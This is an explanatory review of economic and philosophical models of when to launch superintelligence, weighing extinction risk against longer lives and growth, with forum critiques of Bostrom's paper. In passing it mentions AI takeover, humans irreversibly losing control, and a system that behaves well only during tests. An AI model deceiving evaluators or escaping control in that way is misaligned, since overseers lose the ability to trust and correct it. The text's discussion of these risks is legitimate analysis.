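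*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adapts the balance in Binder's rule to this possibility. Its scenario covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that humanity irreversibly loses control of AI. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that they are judgments, not estimates. In the scenario, both operating each model and advancing to a stronger one are dangerous. A pause stops the advances, but the existing models keep running.

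Gan adds up the hazard over time into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. Pausing for 12 months at the start adds 0.018, because the early models aren't very dangerous, and the safety research done in that year cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The new total of 0.51 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that 40%, so the figure isn't a finding, but the case for an early pause doesn't depend on it. If research were a tenth as productive, the pause would still remove about 0.14 from the total while adding less than 0.03.

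A late pause looks very different because by the end of the 18 months the hazard is 1.20 a month, and half of that comes from operating the latest model. Using that model for another month while researchers worked on safety would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe. A developer that could shut the model down could avoid much of this danger, so it matters whether a pause covers using existing systems as well as training new ones.

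In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) extend the argument about dangerous stages. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the risk from that stage, and staying there for ever makes catastrophe certain. They conclude that faster progress lowers total risk if technology will eventually become safe, and makes no difference if it won't.

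That is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it applies much less to AI on its own. The result requires every technology that affects the hazard, including protective ones, to speed up together. It also excludes transition risk, the one-off danger of introducing each new technology. When that danger is fixed for each technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that introducing the technology earlier leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If safety research during a delay would reduce the danger, as Binder assumes, waiting can still be safer.

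Developers might deploy AI in stages, first using weaker or tightly restricted systems to detect new diseases or prevent accidents without taking on the full transition risk. If these early uses cut the background hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year, the best wait before launching a superintelligence would rise from 17 years to 39.

### Stalled progress and unequal outcomes

Nobody knows how fast safety work reduces transition risk, or whether it does so steadily. Suppose some of the risk can never be removed, so the total falls from 50% towards 5% instead of zero. With the other figures unchanged, the best wait is still about 39 years, because the removable part of the risk shrinks as quickly as before, but launching then carries a 6% risk instead of 1%.

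If progress stopped completely, Binder's rule would favour an immediate launch only if nobody expected progress to resume. If the risk is stuck at 20% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting another year lowers the chance of success by 0.08 percentage points. But a 1% chance each year of a breakthrough that removes the risk would raise it by about 0.2 points. Binder notes that the rule identifies only a local optimum, since safety might improve again later. When the background hazard is low, a small chance of such an improvement is enough to justify waiting.

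The model also treats every success as equally good. But a superintelligence could do what its developers intended and still lock in a bad government or a narrow set of values. If people could use extra time to improve institutions, waiting would bring a yearly percentage gain in the value of success as well as a gain in its probability. A gain of 0.1% a year in that value would offset a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and waiting would remain worthwhile as long as both the improvement and the safety work continued.

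How much is lost may also depend on the kind of catastrophe. *The standard case for delaying AI*, another forum post, objects to applying Bostrom's 2003 argument to AI. An asteroid could end all complex life on Earth, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation. If they were conscious and their lives went well, an impartial utilitarian would have to count those lives. The post argues that people who call an AI takeover an existential catastrophe often rely on an unstated preference for the human species. It accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

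Commenters replied that the post gives no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that AI systems would probably not care about the things that make human lives worthwhile. The post's author answered that such a civilisation could also turn out better. That is a reason to give some weight to the chance that an AI civilisation would be valuable, but doing so changes the best launch date less than one might expect. If a takeover preserved half the value of a human future, the acceptable risk in Binder's main example would double to 2% and the wait would fall from 39 years to 32. Launching immediately at a 50% risk would be justified only if one expected a takeover to preserve about 98% of that value.

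## How long should it wait if the aim is the good of people alive now?

In the main example of Binder's rule, humanity does best to wait 39 years before launching a superintelligence, by which time many people alive now would be dead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when to launch if only the interests of people alive now count. He measures those interests by how long and how well people live, and he leaves out questions he calls "arcane", such as whether the world is a simulation. Under most of his assumptions, the best wait is months or years, even if the launch would still carry a substantial risk of killing everyone.

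### Now or never

Bostrom starts by comparing launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that people alive now would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

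If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of killing everyone immediately, the launch would give people an average of 140 more years, over three times the 40 they could expect without it.

The 97% limit depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections too. He adds that the limit applies to the chance of extinction, and that a misaligned system might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher.

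The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment and everyone else lived as before, the tolerable risk would be 77%.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

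The next model allows for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which is 1/40, and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. As in Binder's model, r is the transition risk and s is the rate of safety progress. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − r)/m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

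Someone who waits slightly longer gains in two ways, by living through the extra time and by facing a safer launch. Per year of waiting, these gains come to 1 + sr/m₁ years of life. But the person may die before the launch, which costs m₀(1 − r)/m₁. Setting the gains equal to the cost and solving for r gives the risk at which to launch:

r = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. A starting risk of 50% takes a little over nine years to fall to that threshold, and one of 20% takes eight months. The table lists the thresholds for other rates of progress, with the waits Bostrom reports.

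| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Without any safety progress, the threshold is 97%, the same as in the choice between now and never. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Long waits are best at rates in between, mostly when the starting risk is very high. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years. The paper gives 14.3 years, an error that a commenter found by rerunning the model.

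The model's rule is to launch once the risk falls to a set level, and a year of safety work brings the world a year closer to that level. The same commenter thought that the model might postpone the launch forever, because anyone who ran it again a year later would get the same wait, but that would be true only if the risk never changed.

### Why the threshold is so much higher

Binder's rule gives a threshold of about 1% in an example with similar safety progress, while Bostrom's gives 19%. The formulas are almost the same, and most of the gap comes from the hazard that people escape by launching. Binder considers humanity as a whole, so the hazard is extinction from other causes, set at 0.1% a year in the example. Bostrom considers individuals, so the hazard is death from any cause, set at 2.5% a year.

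Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. An immediate launch gives people now alive 700 more years on average. Waiting nine years raises this to about 910, and waiting 39 years lowers it to about 550. The 39-year wait brings the launch risk below 1%, but in the model only 38% of the people now alive would live to see the launch.

In reality more of them would, because people die too soon in the model. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it also means that about a fifth of the people now alive would die within nine years. At present only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. The wait depends on the death rate around the time of the launch, and using 0.75% instead lowers the threshold from 19% to 6%. The wait then rises from nine years to 20 if the risk starts at 50%, and from eight months to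 11 years if it starts at 20%.

Those longer waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The best waits therefore lie between the two sets of figures. The gap between them is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on his exact numbers. At a 20% risk, a launch that looks urgent can turn out to be worth delaying for most of a decade, even if the moral view stays the same.

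### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then considers people who care less about distant years than near ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 more years they could expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 years at full value, and the 40 years they can expect anyway are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times. This gives them less reason to risk an early launch, so the best launch date is later.

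If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best launch date moves earlier again, because people give up more by waiting. The table shows how the waits change.

| Assumptions | From 20%, risk falling 10% a year | From 50%, risk falling 10% a year | From 50%, risk falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
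| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | None |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The assumptions matter most when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait can be anywhere from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions about time and quality of life that people could reasonably dispute.

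The prospect of a better life after launch justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the risk threshold for launching never rises above 34%, so a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting about three and a half years, however good that life would be. Even someone who cares only about reaching that life wants the best chance of getting there, and while the risk is above 34%, the launch becomes safer faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

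A higher discount rate can also lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on the quality of life after the launch. If life becomes longer but no better, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life also becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people dislike putting off the improvement.

To represent risk aversion, Bostrom gives each extra year of life less value than the one before. He bases how quickly the value falls on studies in health economics. At his middle setting, doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. This lengthens the wait in the middle column from 6.7 years to 8.4, but launching then still carries a 21% risk of extinction.

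Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. But someone as risk-averse as he assumes would, ignoring discounting, accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining years. He notes that few people would take such a bet at 50%. Many would surely refuse it at 30% too, and the waits in the table are too short for them.

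### The old, the sick and the poor

An average also hides large differences in how long each person should want to wait. In the model without discounting, and with risk falling by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch at a 48% risk, so they should wait only four months if the risk starts at 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so launching sooner gains them no extra years of life until ageing begins to raise that rate.

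People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this weighting favours an earlier launch than his tables show, though he doesn't estimate how much earlier. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

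It is less clear whether the old count as worse off, since they have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with only one dose available. He thinks it implausible that the younger one has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible that what matters is how long a person's whole life will be.

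Another view is that a life is complete at around 70, so dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little. If that were right, the best wait would be much longer, because success would be worth less and a failed launch would mainly harm the young, who haven't yet had their 70 years. Bostrom replies that late years seem less valuable now because they so often bring illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

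Many old people would prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. But younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

These models assume that someone could launch today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers can then examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

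In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A starting risk of 50% falls to 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. With the 3% discount rate and moderate risk aversion, the best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

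These pauses, like most of the others in Bostrom's tables for this model, end exactly when the assumed progress slows. If the windfall lasted five years instead of one, the recommended pauses would be correspondingly longer. So the model gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly from the finished system, but it can't be used to estimate how long that period will last.

Bostrom also considers bringing AGI forward. Suppose it would otherwise arrive in 20 years, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. A decision-maker who could have AGI immediately would do best to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 18.7 years ahead of schedule. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then slowing down before deploying it in full.

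Under the accelerated plan, the launch carries a 26% risk of extinction. If AGI arrived after 20 years and the decision-maker then took the best pause, just under a year, the risk would be about 10%. Bostrom's calculation still favours acceleration because many people now alive would die in those 20 years, and because of the discounting.

The accelerated plan also assumes that hurrying doesn't make the first system more dangerous or shrink the windfall. And it works only if the first developer to reach AGI is able to pause. If a rival is a few weeks behind, the developer will have accepted the downsides of hurrying but won't be able to pause.

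### A policy instead of a date

In Bostrom's last main model, unlike the earlier ones, nobody knows how dangerous a launch would be. The system's initial risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and safety work then lowers it as before. Researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and the chance that it fails equals its risk at that moment.

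By the time of the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing lowers the estimate to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%. A single result leaves a lot of doubt, and Bostrom says the tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are better at identifying systems that are clearly terrible.

The best plan changes from a launch date to a policy that specifies, for each set of results, whether to launch or keep working. In the scenario where AGI is available now, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was really 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

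Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In that scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the middle years is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The wait is shorter because people can launch earlier when the test results are good, instead of waiting a long time in case the system is one of the dangerous ones.

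Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has already announced a launch date may not be. The model also relies on the assumption that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, which would not be true of one that behaved well only during tests.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for launching quickly is weaker if people can live much longer without transformative AI. Suppose it became clear that ordinary medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Bostrom says it might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. Death rates would stay at today's level for the first five years and fall to a tenth of that for the other 45, so about as many people would die during the whole wait as die in nine and a half years now.

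His tables show smaller changes, partly because of discounting. In the scenario where AGI is available now and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate drops immediately to 1/1,400. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it rises to 14.9 years. Bostrom doubts that early AI systems will bring such a quick drop, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise around the time AGI becomes possible. If they doubled, the best pause from a starting risk of 80% would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6.

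Commenters on Bostrom's forum post objected that he models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely life extension is without superintelligence. His main tables effectively set that chance at zero. If the average person had a 50% chance of living to receive a treatment that gave them 1,400 years without superintelligence, the tolerable risk of deploying it now rather than never would fall from 97% to 49%.

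Other commenters proposed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during the wait might still have a chance of a long life. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that present preservation methods are good enough, but almost nobody uses them. He wrote that the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people could become safe both individually and collectively. He gave no probabilities, so his reply leaves the objection unanswered.

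### Leaving out future people

The most common objection is that the paper counts only people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found the idea that the far future should be a priority. Oliver Habryka, a commenter on the forum, compared this person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone to reach a goal. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a remote chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

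Bostrom answered that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

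Habryka is right on that point, and a small change to the model shows how much it matters. A commenter recalculated the waits assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 more years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half, the wait is at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

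So a modest concern for the future is enough to favor a long delay over a nearly immediate launch. Near the best launch date for people now alive, waiting longer harms them only slightly but makes humanity much more likely to survive. A moral parliament would probably recognize this as a good trade even if the person-affecting faction held most of the seats.

### What people want for themselves

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that even if only existing people counted, a count of good years would leave out other things they want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Häggström makes the same complaint. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and that most people would think it mad to ask.

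Bostrom replied that he had considered people's concern for their children, and that their concern for their parents has the opposite effect. AI might also help people understand the world better. He said that the wish for humanity to continue belonged in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had left for possible future work. This is hard to accept, because a view that counts the interests of existing people could include that wish. If a woman alive today wants humanity to outlast her, extinction would frustrate her wish whatever it did to her lifespan.

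It is unclear how strongly people hold this wish. One commenter doubted that it outweighs people's interest in their own lives, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked the question in its simplest form. Falling birth rates are weak evidence, since a couple can decide against another child and still be horrified at the thought of no more children anywhere.

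### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. A commenter applied this reading to a technology that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so launching it would pass the same test as a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet almost everybody would find it monstrous. The commenter added that the risk of extinction is worse in one way, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

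Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as risk aversion. He also saw moral differences between the cases. Killing people at random may be worse than letting technological progress continue, even if the expected results are the same. The lottery would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

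The reply about inequality has some force, but it makes the deal worse and does not improve the gamble. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress to continue is a better defense for a government that declines to ban AI than for a developer, because a company that launches a system with a known 20% chance of killing everyone is imposing that risk on other people. Most legal systems would not excuse a factory owner who imposed the same risk on a town, even if the townspeople would live longer on average.

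Another commenter observed that failure could also be worse than death. A superintelligence that served a small group might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models assign zero value to everything after a failed launch, so they leave out outcomes that people would rather die than live through.

### Analysis or advice?

Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. But Häggström expects people to use the paper as a case for acceleration anyway, and he dreads policymakers reading it. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows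 from a particular moral assumption.

Bostrom states the assumption openly, even in his abstract, but few politicians will know what a person-affecting stance is, and the heart patient and "swift to harbor" are easier to remember. When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom agreed that people might well quote the paper that way. He said he had no comparative advantage in staying on message, and that trying much harder to do so would probably remove whatever value his work had.

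Häggström also faults the paper for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, and Bostrom replied that the patient does make the final decision and that an analysis can help inform it. With superintelligence, there are eight billion patients with different prognoses. A launch date that gives an 85-year-old the best odds would expose a healthy 20-year-old to a large risk that another decade or two of safety work might have removed.

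## How much risk would faster economic growth justify?

Bostrom's life-years model favours an early launch mainly because people might live much longer, but many people who want AI soon hope instead to be richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of extinction faster growth could justify. His answers range from almost none to about one in three, depending mostly on how much better life gets as people become very rich.

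### How long to run the machine

In Jones's first model, a planner has an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for as long as it runs. Each year of running it also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever. The planner maximises the chance of survival times the welfare of the survivors:

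e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer brings more growth but puts everything at risk. To compare the two, Jones uses the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c). The planner should run the AI until

δ × v(c) = g

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, the planner should stop using it when v reaches 10. At a 2% yearly risk, the stopping point is 5, which Americans have already passed, so the planner should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

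The growth needed to raise v from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table shows his results for the 1% risk.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

### Why the answer swings so much

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling. If a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6, a year with infinite wealth is worth only 7, so gaining infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death. When γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the maximum justified risk is one in 13.

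A γ of 1 also implies, strangely, that halving the yearly risk to 0.5% would raise the total risk from 33% to 50%, because the planner would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40. With γ at 2, the same improvement would raise the total only from 4% to 5%.

Jones, like most of the economics literature, prefers values of γ above 1, partly because at 1 or below the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But economists estimate γ from people's choices among things they can already buy, and no amount of money could have bought antibiotics in 1800. The ceiling on utility is a good reason not to risk extinction for more of what rich people already have, but a weaker reason when AI would produce things that nobody has yet.

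### Ordinary growth and longer lives

The first model also overstates what AI adds, because the economy stops growing when the planner switches the AI off. If consumption kept growing at 2% a year afterwards, and the planner discounted the future at 2%, the 40 years in the table would fall to 30. With γ at 2, the planner would never switch the AI on.

Jones's second model includes this ordinary growth. The planner now decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

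| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of about 7%. That is half of one in seven, because ordinary growth would eventually provide half the benefit anyway.

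Halving the death rate would justify far more risk than infinite wealth would. As Jones puts it, longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk. A tenth television adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra decade of life is worth nearly as much as the decade before. In his model, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, which alone justifies a 25% existential risk, so the economic case for a dangerous launch rests mainly on medical progress.

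### If the planner can wait

The planner in Jones's model must either accept the risk as it stands or refuse it. Jones notes in his conclusion that it may be better to delay until safety work has lowered the risk, and that his cutoffs apply once the risk can fall no further.

Letting the planner in Jones's second model delay launch greatly lowers the tolerable risk. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth without longer lives, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. With γ at 2, a 4% risk passes Jones's test, but the planner does better by waiting 11 years and launching at about 1.3%. With γ at 1, a 30% risk passes, but the planner does best by waiting about 16 years, until the risk is just under 6%. If safety work cut the risk by only 1% a year, the planner with γ at 2 would accept the 4% risk and launch immediately.

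These results are easy to get wrong. In an earlier extension of Jones's model, not pausing appeared optimal in most of the cases covered. In August 2025 the extension's author reported that the code had found local optima rather than global ones, and that with the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some of those cases.

### Getting rich enough to be careful

In Jones's model, the planner faces no danger once the AI is off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the world is already dangerous, but argue that growth can make it safer. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying more things, so they will give up more consumption for safety.

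In the model, the yearly hazard is δ̄A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people don't sacrifice for safety. At first people sacrifice nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, they start to cut x, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise people keep valuing extra consumption too highly to reduce the hazard fast enough.

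In this version, technology itself raises the hazard, which answers Thorstad's objection to Aschenbrenner's first version. The conclusion isn't always hopeful. In his 2019 summary of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the economy and research yields less and less.

In their worked example, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from here on. A sudden leap of ten years' progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An AI that provided this leap would make humanity safer only if launching it carried a risk below about 1.1%. Even a leap past the whole dangerous period would justify a risk of at most 35%.

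According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may well be high. But in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the pace of experimentation more than doubles the yearly risk. That seems likely for AI, since developers who release new systems in quick succession have less time to learn from each one.

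The case for faster growth also depends on governments using wealth to improve safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 post described one such failure: fear of being conquered can drive a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. Companies can face similar pressure. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to devote less of the total to safety and more to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Growth doesn't ease such a race, because a richer market makes winning more valuable.

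### From one in two to one in 87,000

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it begins well aligned, there is still a probability p₄ that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change, which leads to disaster later. The chance of doom is then

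p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a probability of one half, the total probability is 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such values only as illustrations. In their model, explosive growth requires the takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The greatest benefits therefore can't be had without the danger.

They then set aside the later kind of disaster and calculate how high p₃ could be before a planner would do better without AI. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the limit is 45% when γ (their θ) is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about one in 87,000 when it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows 0.28%.) They conclude that even a low chance of catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety.

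The very small figures hold only if people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is barely worth living, which is implausible. With γ at 1.5, that ratio makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, while Jones uses a value of six. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16% when γ is 1.5, and from one in 87,000 to about 8% when γ is 2. There is still a case for safety spending after this correction, but no longer one for a near-total ban on risk.

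### What safety is worth

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build the AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

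His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. He sets γ at 2 and gives future generations no weight. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones doesn't know the starting risk or how well spending reduces it, so he runs the model ten million times with different values for both, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in a third of the runs, because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify.

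That smaller figure is more useful. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, and no research field could usefully spend a sixth of the economy's output next year. If more spending can't make transformative AI safer quickly, people may have to delay deploying it.

Gan estimates what customers might lose from that. In Gan's scenario, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. In one version, all the freed chips also go to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If safety research is as productive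 as Gan's main scenario assumes, a developer can keep to the same limits on monthly risk and delay while customers lose 4.1%. These losses are small beside a 75% chance of catastrophe, though they rest on the same guesswork as Gan's other figures.

### Who takes the risk and who gets the money

Jones assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth and the danger. Everyone would share the danger of extinction, but the owners of AI companies might keep much of the growth. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble, since extra consumption benefits them more. In his first model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, compared with only 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average. But a poor person who gets none of the growth has no reason to accept any risk for it.

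Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the deployment decision, and think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. If they are right, modeling a planner who represents the average person can help us judge the decision but not predict it well.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple model, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse.

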